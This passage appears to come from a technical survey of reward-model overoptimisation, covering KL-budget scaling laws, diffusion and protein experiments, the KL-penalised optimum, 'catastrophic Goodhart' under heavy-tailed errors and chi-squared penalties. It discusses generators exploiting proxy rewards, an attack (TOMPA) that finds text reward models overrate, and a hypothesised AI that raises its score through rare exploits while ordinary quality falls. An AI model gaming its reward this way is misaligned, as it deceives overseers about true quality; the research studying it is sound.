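Overoptimisation is hard to spot during training. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had little or no correlation with the win rate, so a developer who watched only that accuracy could miss a decline in the win rate.

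### How much divergence the data can support

These experiments show that the true objective peaks, but not how the useful divergence depends on the amount of preference data. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias propose a law for this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Under their law, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats. A larger budget therefore stops helping once K passes a multiple of ln M.

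Part of this law is a theorem about the simplified model described earlier, with Gaussian true rewards and a fraction p of the responses relevant to each prompt. In that model the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the usual ceiling for a divergence budget. The part with M comes from counting the responses the developer has compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and picking any other response gains nothing on average because the developer knows nothing about it. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even a developer who knew their exact rewards could do no better than choose the best of them, and the best of N Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

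Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. The developer fixes a set of about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once. This takes about M comparisons and reveals the full ranking if the labels have no noise. For each prompt, the generator picks e^K of the relevant ranked responses at random and returns the best, which uses at most K nats. When both the budget and the number of relevant ranked responses are large, the gain is about σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

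The two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2 in the limit, but the gap can be wider at realistic sizes. In the earlier example of 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the upper bound allows 8.7 nats, but the construction ranks only 774 responses. About eight of them are relevant to any one prompt, so it gains little from more than about 2 nats. The theory is more precise about growth, with ten times as much data adding between 1.2 and 2.3 nats to the useful budget. In best-of-n, drawing ten times as many samples adds 2.3 nats of divergence.

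The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they fall. The proxy in the construction is the expected true reward given the data. When a generator maximises this proxy, its average true reward equals the average proxy reward, so a larger budget can never lower its expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the budget K in proportion to ln(pM) and warn that faster growth risks overoptimisation. Their evidence for a decline is empirical and comes from proxies that networks learned imperfectly.

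To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model adapted by Nvidia as the gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. A separate Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot-comparison site. The researchers paired the responses to each prompt, which gave 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and all 300,000 of them. To make the training sets larger, they added prompts and kept the number of comparisons per prompt fixed.

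They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For best-of-n, they tried values of n up to 8,192, which gives a KL divergence from the base of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score. They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses by the exponential of their proxy score and so approximates the optimum under a KL penalty. They then fitted four functions of M to the peak gold gains of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data.

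The table gives R² for some of these fits, where 1 would be perfect. In the noisy runs, the gold model's preferences were sampled according to the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | noiseless | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
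| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The headline fits of between 97% and 99% are for noiseless labels. With noisy labels, which are closer to real human data, R² ranges from 0.947 to 0.963. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √ln M over ln M is much weaker. Statistical tests favour √ln M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but ln M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two functions are hard to distinguish because, if they are scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ in between by more than about 4% of the total rise.

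The fits test how the height of the peak depends on M, but not whether the divergence at which the peak occurs grows with ln M, as the budget rule requires. The researchers found each peak using gold scores, which a developer with real users would not have. They used no human labels, and they trained no generator, because both methods only choose among or reweight responses that the base model had already written. The theory assumes that gold rewards are Gaussian. They weren't exactly Gaussian on any of the four prompts the researchers examined closely, but the formula still fit well.

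### Images, proteins and molecules

The same plots are harder to draw for image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise over many steps, and its developers usually can't calculate how likely the finished picture is. They therefore replace the KL divergence of the finished pictures with a sum of the divergences at each step, as *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) explains. That sum can overstate the drift, because two models may produce the same picture through different intermediate steps.

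Researchers therefore often check image quality with measures that were not part of the training objective. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) uses a model's estimate of how attractive a picture is as the reward. It checks for overoptimisation with two other scores, one for how well the picture matches the prompt and one for human preference, and measures variety separately. For two of the rival methods, the sample pictures come from the last checkpoint before a significant collapse, so they show what those methods can do if training is stopped in time.

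*ReDiF* (2025) trained a fast image generator to imitate a slower one, with a reward based on how similar the two models' pictures were according to a set of image encoders. Late in training, the reward kept rising or stayed at its maximum after the pictures had stopped improving. When training continued past the planned stopping point, the pictures developed structured artifacts that the reward did not penalise. The encoders do not detect some changes in an image, so training can alter those features without lowering the reward.

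The researchers concluded that they couldn't use the reward to decide when to stop training. They chose the training length using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. Their method also included a KL term, but they did not isolate its effect and switched it off in some runs.

Fidelity can suffer even when the objective has a natural stopping point. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) trained generators to match a target statistic while staying as close as possible to the base in KL divergence. One of their base models generated pictures of wild animals, about 36% of which were lions, while foxes and wolves together made up less than 7%. They trained it to generate six species in equal proportions. This reduced the total variation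 distance from the target from 0.306 to 0.101, but FID worsened from 15.9 to 21.0, even after they balanced the species in the real images used for comparison. About 8% of the new pictures showed animals outside the wildlife class, and some blended several animals.

For proteins, Smith and colleagues could measure validity more directly, by counting "design failures", or structures that did not meet their criteria for a plausible protein. The base models rarely produced beta strands, a common structural element in natural proteins, so the researchers trained two models to match the mix of structures found in nature. For Genie2, a small diffusion model, this training shrank the gap to natural proteins nearly fivefold but raised the design failure rate to 14%. Adding noise during sampling, the usual way to get more variety, raised it to 74%. Careful training close to the base therefore reduced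 validity much less than adding noise did.

In the molecule experiment by De Santi and colleagues, which method did better depended on the score reported. They trained a molecule generator to find low-energy structures and compared a standard method, which maximises the average score under a KL penalty, with their own, which aims for the best 0.2% of samples. The standard method had the higher average score (29.1 against 27.5), while theirs scored higher on the best 0.2% (41.8 against 39.7). Both scores measure only the objective, not whether the molecules kept the other properties of the training data.

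In a simpler two-dimensional test, the same researchers replaced the KL penalty with a transport distance, which measures how far probability has to move and can penalise movement in some directions more than others. Both this method and the standard one reached an average reward of 35.0, but the standard method moved the distribution more than twice as far (4.67 against 1.95), so generators with the same reward can differ widely in how far they have drifted from the base.

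*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports a similar result for images. It adds a reward for keeping the distribution of finished pictures close to the base's, or for keeping it varied. Across several tasks, models trained this way matched the highest reward of those trained with a KL penalty, with up to 29% more diversity and no greater drift from the base. However, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* warns that a generator may exploit a diversity bonus at the expense of the main objective, and describes a version of the bonus with a limit.

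### Comparing divergences and trusting the gold score

Gao and colleagues advise against reading a safe number of nats off one of these curves and using it elsewhere. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while under reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A peak at 6 nats for best-of-n therefore gives little guidance on where to stop a reinforcement learning run. Some changes to a generator also increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a small, well-chosen change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

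The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. But reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher peak gold score.

A bigger problem is that the gold model is itself a proxy. Comparing a small reward model with this larger one doesn't show how far the larger one departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that reward models may make correlated mistakes. If the gold model shares an error with the proxy, exploiting that error raises both scores and appears as an improvement in the plot. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, which has the same problem.

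In one example from the 2022 experiments, the prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a reply about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a sentence about potholes letting water through the road surface, which is wrong but had the highest gold score of the three, 0.55. Individual questions like this one follow the average curve only loosely.

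Gao and colleagues also thought the generators behind the 2022 curves were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected that more capable systems might one day do so, and cautioned that the fitted curves might then no longer hold.

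## The KL penalty and what it leaves unbounded

The experiments above used KL divergence mainly to measure drift. Developers also use it to limit drift, by subtracting a multiple of it from the average proxy score during training. The generator that maximises this difference has an exact formula, which shows that the penalty discourages some changes strongly and others hardly at all.

### The optimum is a reweighted base distribution

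The developer maximises

J(π) = (average of s(x) under π) − λ × KL(π‖p₀),

where s(x) is the proxy score and λ is the price of one nat in points of score. (Many papers write β instead of λ.) The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(x)/p₀(x)) under π, so both terms are averages under π and can go into one:

J(π) = −λ × average under π of [ln(π(x)/p₀(x)) − s(x)/λ].

The bracket equals the logarithm of π(x) divided by p₀(x) × exp(s(x)/λ). Those products do not usually add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a probability distribution:

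π*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(s(x)/λ) / Z.

Writing the objective in terms of π* leaves

J(π) = λ ln Z − λ × KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every generator. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof, which requires Z to be finite. Z is always finite when the scores have an upper limit, but it can be infinite when they don't.

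*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best generator has the same form when a budget K replaces the penalty. As λ falls, the divergence of π* rises from zero towards −ln(base probability of the top-scoring outputs). Each budget in between corresponds to one value of λ, so the penalty and the budget give the same curve of score against divergence. The slope of that curve is λ, the extra score gained per additional nat of divergence. For example, if scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a budget of 8 nats corresponds to λ = σ/4.

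### What the penalty weight changes

Z cancels when one compares two outputs:

π*(x)/π*(y) = (p₀(x)/p₀(y)) × exp((s(x) − s(y))/λ).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses such ratios to explain why generators lose variety under a KL penalty. If one answer scores 0.01 points more than another, λ = 0.1 multiplies its relative probability by about 1.1. With λ = 0.001, the factor is about 22,000, so the second answer practically disappears.

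If two answers have the same score, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base for any λ. For example, if the base gives one correct answer 50 times less often than another with the same score, that answer remains 50 times rarer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, when the number of outputs is finite, the optimum cannot collapse, because every output the base can produce keeps a probability above zero. This gives little practical assurance. If the KL penalty's weight λ is 0.001 and an answer scores 0.1 points below the best one, its probability relative to the best answer falls by a factor of e^100, so in practice no user will see it.

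The ratio formula also suggests a remedy, because two outputs become equally likely when the rarer one scores higher by λ times the logarithm of their base ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the scores of good but rare outputs by this amount. The bonus is only 0.004 points for the answer that is 50 times rarer, with λ = 0.001. In their tests on language models and a molecule generator, the change increased diversity without lowering quality.

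All of this describes the exact optimum, which a neural network may be unable to represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this case for scores that mark outputs as valid or invalid. As λ falls, the exact optimum approaches the base distribution restricted to valid outputs, with their variety intact. Suppose that half of the base's outputs are valid, but the network can reach only 95% validity while keeping its variety, at a divergence of 0.49 nats. If it instead repeats one valid output that has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, its validity is 100% and its divergence is 9.21 nats. Repetition raises the average score by 0.05 and the divergence by 8.72 nats, so it gives a higher penalised score whenever λ is below about 0.006. A weak KL penalty can thus favour collapse even though the exact optimum is varied. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction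 and gives no threshold for real models.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then rescales. The formula for π* does the same, with the base distribution as the prior and exp(s(x)/λ) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude that training with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian inference. They introduce an imaginary yes-or-no observation that is "yes" for output x with probability exp(s(x)/λ). The distribution of outputs given a "yes" is exactly π*. The scores must be zero or less, because a probability can't exceed one. But subtracting a constant from every score leaves π* unchanged, so the construction works for any scores with an upper limit.

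For example, let the score be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and let λ = 1. The likelihood is then that probability, and π* is the base distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If two texts are equally common in the base and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being inoffensive, the first becomes three times as common as the second. With λ = 0.5 it becomes nine times as common, as if two independent judges had both approved the text. A developer could produce the λ = 1 distribution without any training, by sampling texts from the base and keeping each one with probability equal to its probability of being inoffensive.

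Training replaces this filter with a network that approximates π*, a technique called variational inference. Dividing the objective by λ gives ln Z − KL(π‖π*), which is a lower bound on the log probability of a "yes". Training raises this bound. On this account, the penalty is part of the target's definition, and removing it leaves plain score maximisation, which has no prior to update.

Some alignment researchers disputed this justification when they discussed it with Korbak. They argued that the best answer to a question is not random, so a well-trained generator should often give the same answer every time. If a developer wants ten different samples, they said, the objective should reward variety directly rather than through closeness to ordinary web text. They saw the penalty as a practical device that keeps the generator exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model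 can follow.

Others in the discussion replied that people may never be able to score some qualities reliably, such as truthfulness, and that staying close to existing text protects against bad feedback in those cases. They also pointed out that someone who wants a model that predicts the world has a principled reason to condition its distribution and not change it otherwise.

The algebra cannot settle this disagreement, because it holds for any scores, even ones with no probabilistic meaning. The score in the example was the logarithm of a real probability, but a typical reward model returns a number fitted to pairwise comparisons, and treating its exponential as a likelihood is a choice. Bayes' rule also does not determine λ, which sets how many times the same evidence counts.

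*Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out that while λ stays above zero, the base keeps influencing the result however many comparisons people provide. In ordinary statistics, the pull towards a starting model weakens as data accumulate, but if the developer lets λ fall to zero here, the optimum becomes a single answer. The paper instead assumes that an ideal generator exists and that people tend to prefer whichever reply it would give more often. Minimising the KL divergence from the trained generator to the ideal one then produces the usual RLHF objective plus an entropy bonus, which keeps the outputs varied without relying on the base. Under further assumptions, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of comparisons. The assumption about preferences is questionable for replies of different lengths, since any particular long answer is improbable even for a generator that writes excellent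 long answers.

### The other direction

Researchers often call KL(π‖target) "mode-seeking" and KL(target‖π) "mode-covering". KL(π‖target) is large only if the generator produces outputs that are rare under the target, so it can stay fairly low even when the generator misses some of the target's peaks, or modes. KL(target‖π) grows large if the generator misses any of them. Lambert notes that supervised fine-tuning minimises the mode-covering divergence and reinforcement learning minimises the mode-seeking one. In his illustration, reinforcement learning forgets less, although he notes that one might expect the opposite from these divergences. Minimising the mode-seeking divergence lets the generator move one of its peaks towards the new target and leave the others alone, whereas covering the whole target takes probability away from old skills.

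These labels describe the distance to a target. A KL penalty measures the distance to the base, and GX-Chen and colleagues warn that the intuitions do not carry over. If the developer penalises KL(p₀‖π) instead, the optimum has a different formula. Adding a little probability to output x raises the penalised objective at the rate s(x) + λ × p₀(x)/π(x). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every output, since otherwise moving probability would improve the result. Calling the common rate μ gives

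π(x) = λ × p₀(x) / (μ − s(x)),

where μ lies above the top score and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For the three replies with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and λ = 0.25, the usual penalty gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. The reversed penalty gives 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. It puts more probability on both the worst reply and the best one, so it is not simply the more diverse option.

The two penalties also differ on outputs that the base cannot produce. KL(π‖p₀) is infinite if the generator ever produces one, whereas KL(p₀‖π) can stay small. For example, a generator that samples from the base half the time and otherwise writes texts the base could never write has a KL(p₀‖π) of only 0.69 nats. KL(p₀‖π) is therefore a poor safeguard against strange outputs with high scores.

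*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the usual direction of the KL penalty worked better than the reverse in a maths experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The paper suggests that the reversed penalty kept more variety than the task needed. The earlier tests on 8-billion-parameter models had found little difference between the two directions.

### How much a budget allows a rare event to grow

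A developer may care less about average drift than about whether the generator will start to do something that the base almost never did. Consider any set of outputs, such as all replies that recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. Let q be its total probability under the base and α its total probability under the generator. Then

KL(π‖p₀) ≥ α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

The right side is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities α and q. A generator reaches this minimum by multiplying the probability of every dangerous reply by the same factor, α/q, and rescaling all the others equally. Any further change to the mix of replies adds divergence.

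Suppose that training raises the probability of a dangerous reply from one in a million to one in a hundred. That reply contributes 0.01 × ln(10,000) = 0.092 nats to the KL divergence, and the other replies together contribute about −0.010 if their relative probabilities stay the same, so this ten-thousandfold increase requires only 0.08 nats. The KL divergence is small because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio under the generator. The logarithm turns 10,000 into 9.2, and the average multiplies this by the reply's new probability, 0.01.

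A simpler bound follows from the same inequality:

α ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

The table gives the exact maximum probability of the event for three budgets.

| Budget K (nats) | Base: 1 in a thousand | Base: 1 in a million | Base: 1 in a billion | Base: 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% | 39% |

A KL budget of 10 nats rules out very little. An event that the base model produces at least once in about 22,000 outputs can become certain, and a one-in-a-trillion event can happen 39% of the time. Best-of-n reaches 10 nats at about 60,000 samples, so this is a realistic amount of divergence.

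The budget does limit much rarer events. If the base gives a particular long text a log probability of −1,000, a budget of 10 nats lets the generator produce it at most about 1% of the time. But people usually worry about a kind of failure that many texts share, and those texts together can be vastly more probable than any one of them.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A budget permits these increases, but whether an optimiser has a reason to use them depends on the scores. Making an output slightly more common raises the average score a lot only if that output's score is enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when such scores defeat a KL penalty.

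They write the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and mainly distinguish between light and heavy tails. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws, where that probability falls like 1/t³ for example, have heavy tails.

The first theorem assumes that the base's proxy scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite average. Then, for any target score and any positive KL budget, some generator reaches the target within the budget.

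The proof constructs that generator. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above it to c/t, without changing their relative proportions. The average score rises by roughly c or more, because outputs worth at least t now appear with probability c/t. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/P(score > t)),

where P is the probability under the base. With a heavy tail, the logarithm eventually becomes smaller than a × t for any positive a, so the divergence falls below a × c. Since a can be as small as one likes, the divergence approaches zero as t rises, while the gain of c remains.

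Suppose P(score > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, so the base's average score is 1.5. If the generator produces scores above 1,000 once in a hundred outputs, its average rises by about 15 points with a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by about the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(score > t) = e^(−t), then log(1/P(score > t)) would equal t, and raising the average by c points this way would require a divergence of close to c nats, however high the threshold.

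Kwa and colleagues apply this to language models by using the fact that the score depends only on the finished text. The generator can therefore reweight whole texts by their scores alone, so the divergence between the text distributions equals the divergence between the score distributions. A model that writes one token at a time can reproduce any such reweighting exactly.

Kwa and colleagues' second theorem is that if the true value is light-tailed under the base, its average under the generator approaches the base's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. It follows from the two theorems that a generator can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and almost no KL divergence from the base, yet have a true value no better than the base's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". Such a generator behaves like the base nearly all the time but occasionally produces something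 with an extremely high proxy score.

This result requires the true value to be light-tailed, but the error need not be independent of it. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the same result, offers no guarantee for heavy-tailed values. "Catastrophic" refers to the loss of all gain in true value, so the theorem itself doesn't predict a disaster.

The derivation of π* also fails when the scores have heavy tails. The average of exp(s(x)/λ) under the base is then infinite for every λ, so Z is infinite and the penalised objective has no best generator, however large the penalty weight.

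The result is much more favourable with light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. This is easiest to see with normal distributions, where the factor exp((value + error)/λ) splits into exp(value/λ) × exp(error/λ), so the true value has the same distribution as if the developer had optimised it directly with the same λ. The error increases the divergence but does not reduce the gain in true value at that λ.

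The same split between light and heavy tails appears when the developer instead optimises by accepting only outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted outputs falls back to the base's average as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from one extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

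### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether reward models of the time had heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with the 7-billion-parameter Starling and a model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by a Llama chat model.

The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier. The Llama texts are the better test because a chat model is a far more realistic base than random tokens.

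Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Their best sequence scored 2.24, but its log probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A generator that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise matched the base model would have a divergence of 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. At the same divergence, a developer could restrict the base model to its best 1 in 600,000 outputs, which would raise the score far more. The search therefore found no exploit of the kind the theorem describes, although it covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

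Both of these reward models date from 2023. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described commonly used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails to study them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against a smaller proxy and raised the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign, which makes extreme scores much larger without changing the ranking of any two replies. A stronger reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, served as the gold reward.

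Under a KL penalty with these modified scores, the gold score rose and then fell sharply while the proxy score generally kept climbing. Because the rankings were the same as before, the size of the scores alone must have caused the difference from the unmodified runs. Penalties based on Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL, avoided the decline when the order was 2 or higher. But every penalty had a weight of 1, and the higher-order divergences are never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

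The second experiment used a real reward-model weakness instead of artificial scores. An attack called TOMPA trains a generator to find token sequences, including nonsense, that a reward model overrates, in this case an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. With a KL penalty, the scores of the trained generator's outputs had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the divergence grew, the target's score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

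This is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may appear. The theorem's premise is about the scores of samples from the base model, but these scores came from a generator trained to attack the reward model. The set-up also made the attack easier, because the reward model saw the reply's tokens without the prompt. Still, light tails in a sample from the base model do not prove that an optimiser will find no extreme scores.

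### Clipped scores and the limits of training

The theorem does not apply if a developer bounds the scores. If every score lies between 0 and B, a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average score by at most B√(K/2), so the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. With scores between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.08 nats can add at most 0.2 points. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded or light-tailed score prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

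One objection to clipping rewards is that it can misrepresent the goal. Profits from trading stocks are heavy-tailed, and clipping can give an agent the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. This is less of a concern when the reward is already a rough proxy, as in Atari games, where researchers clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

The limit also has to apply to individual scores rather than to their average. Suppose a developer puts the average score through a function with an upper limit and subtracts the KL divergence. With heavy-tailed scores, a generator can bring the function's value close to its limit with almost no divergence. All near-optimal generators then stay close to the base and gain almost no true value.

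Limiting the scores does not make the proxy accurate, either. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies RLHF with clipped rewards when users disagree about what they want. It bounds how far the average benefit to users falls short of the best achievable average. In a representative case, this bound grows in proportion to the largest log density ratio between the distribution that produced the compared replies and the base distribution. When the two distributions are the same, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

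Another reply is that the theorem proves only that bad generators exist. Kwa and colleagues agree that many other generators also score highly and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. When λ is fixed, they think it more likely that the score and the divergence both grow, in which case the true value could grow too. The bad outputs may also be hard to find. In the power-law example, only one in a billion outputs from the base scores above 1,000, so ordinary training would probably never sample one. A generator that had already learned part of the exploit would find the rest much more easily.

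Kwa and colleagues are less optimistic about training with a fixed limit on divergence, which developers approximate by adjusting λ to hold the divergence near a target. They imagine an AI that can vary the quality of its responses, the frequency of its exploits and the severity of each one. More severe exploits are rarer under the base, so they use up more of the allowed divergence, and the AI has to reduce divergence elsewhere. Once exploits provide most of the score, making them less frequent would reduce the score a lot, while making ordinary responses worse would reduce it only a little. They therefore expect quality to fall back towards the base's level. The argument is informal, and they did not test it.

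### When the error depends on the true value

According to the theorem, the true value should keep rising when errors are independent and light-tailed, but in the experiments of Gao and colleagues the gold score peaked and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, because the features that fool a reward model may also make a reply worse. Alternatively, they suggest, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

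Dependence between the error and the true value can cause trouble even when it isn't obvious. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value has a standard normal distribution. The error has mean zero and variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every true value, and its tails are light. But a very high proxy score is much more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre output than from an exceptional output, so further selection eventually stops raising the true value of the selected outputs. The limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because mediocre outputs with true values near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score.

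Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two other kinds of dependence. In the first, the value and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among outputs whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average true value is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If a is larger than b, this always rises with m. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and no covariance, each extra point of proxy score adds 0.67 points of true value, and a covariance of 0.4 reduces this to 0.61. The fraction doesn't depend on m, so if raising the score on a proxy of this kind increases true value at first, it continues to do so. A peak in true value like the one Gao and colleagues measured requires a different form of dependence.

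The second case combines a heavy-tailed error with a true value that is never negative and averages 1. Large errors occur mainly on outputs with little true value. As the threshold on the proxy score rises, the average true value of the outputs above it falls to zero, the lowest it can be. In one version, the probability of an error above t is 1/t², and outputs with a proxy score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. A lighter tail makes the decline faster in this family, because a given large error then occurs with an even lower true value.

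When proxy scores are light-tailed and their errors may depend on the true value, a developer who knows only the KL divergence and the distribution of scores cannot tell whether the true value will keep rising, level off or fall. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* concluded that, without independence, theory can predict practically nothing about optimising a proxy. That is largely right for light-tailed scores but goes too far for heavy-tailed ones, since the theorem about near-zero divergence does not assume independence. The commenter also asked why errors should have heavier tails than true value.

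## Chi-squared and other f-divergence penalties

Under a KL penalty, a rare output can become thousands of times more common with little increase in the penalty, which depends only on the logarithm of the density ratio. Developers can change this by penalising a different f-divergence. The function f determines how heavily each density ratio is penalised, and therefore how quickly an output's probability rises with its score and how large the proxy's errors can become as the generator drifts.

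### One formula for every penalty

The developer now maximises

(average of s(x) under π) − λ × (average of f(w(x)) under p₀),

where w(x) is the density ratio. The earlier argument for the reversed KL penalty works for any f. Adding a little probability to output x raises the average score at the rate s(x) and the penalty at the rate λ × f′(w(x)), where f′ is the slope of f. At the optimum, the difference between these rates is the same number, μ, for every output that the generator still produces. Therefore f′(w(x)) = (s(x) − μ)/λ, and

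w(x) = (f′)⁻¹((s(x) − μ)/λ),

with a ratio of zero wherever the formula would give a negative number. Here (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of f′, and μ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wu and colleagues state this formula for functions whose slope is invertible and has no value at w = 0, which guarantees that every output keeps some probability. Chi-squared does not meet that condition, so it needs the cut-off at zero.

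The table applies the formula to an extreme case. The base gives one reply a probability of one in a million, the proxy scores it 1 and every other reply 0, and λ is 0.25. The last column shows that reply's probability at the optimum.

| Penalty | f(w) | Density ratio at the optimum | Rare reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖p₀) | w ln w | exp((s − μ)/λ − 1) | 0.005% |
| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | 1 + (s − μ)/(2λ), or zero | 0.0003% |
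| Chi-squared plus KL | (w − 1)² + w ln w | close to linear for large ratios | 0.00025% |
| KL(p₀‖π) | −ln w | λ/(μ − s) | 75% |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of w − 1 | no formula, since f′ has no inverse | 100% |

The ratio grows exponentially with the score under KL and linearly under chi-squared. Under KL(p₀‖π), it is a reciprocal that rises steeply as the score approaches μ. For the rare reply to reach a probability of one half, the weight λ would have to fall to about 0.07 under KL and to about one millionth under chi-squared. Under KL(p₀‖π), a weight of 0.5 is low enough, however rare the reply is. These weights are not directly comparable, because a unit of chi-squared does not represent the same amount of drift as a nat of KL.

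If the chi-squared formula gives no negative ratios, μ is the average score under the base. For the three replies with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, setting λ = 0.25 gives ratios of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and so probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The KL penalty with the same λ favours high-scoring outputs more strongly, and gave 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. But chi-squared can remove low-scoring outputs completely, which a KL penalty never does. In this example, it drops the plain reply if λ falls below 0.125.

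When all scores lie within a range of R points, the chi-squared optimum makes no output more than 1 + R/(2λ) times as likely as before. The corresponding limit for KL is exp(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 0.05, the limit is 11 for chi-squared and about 485 million for KL.

### Why total variation is weak

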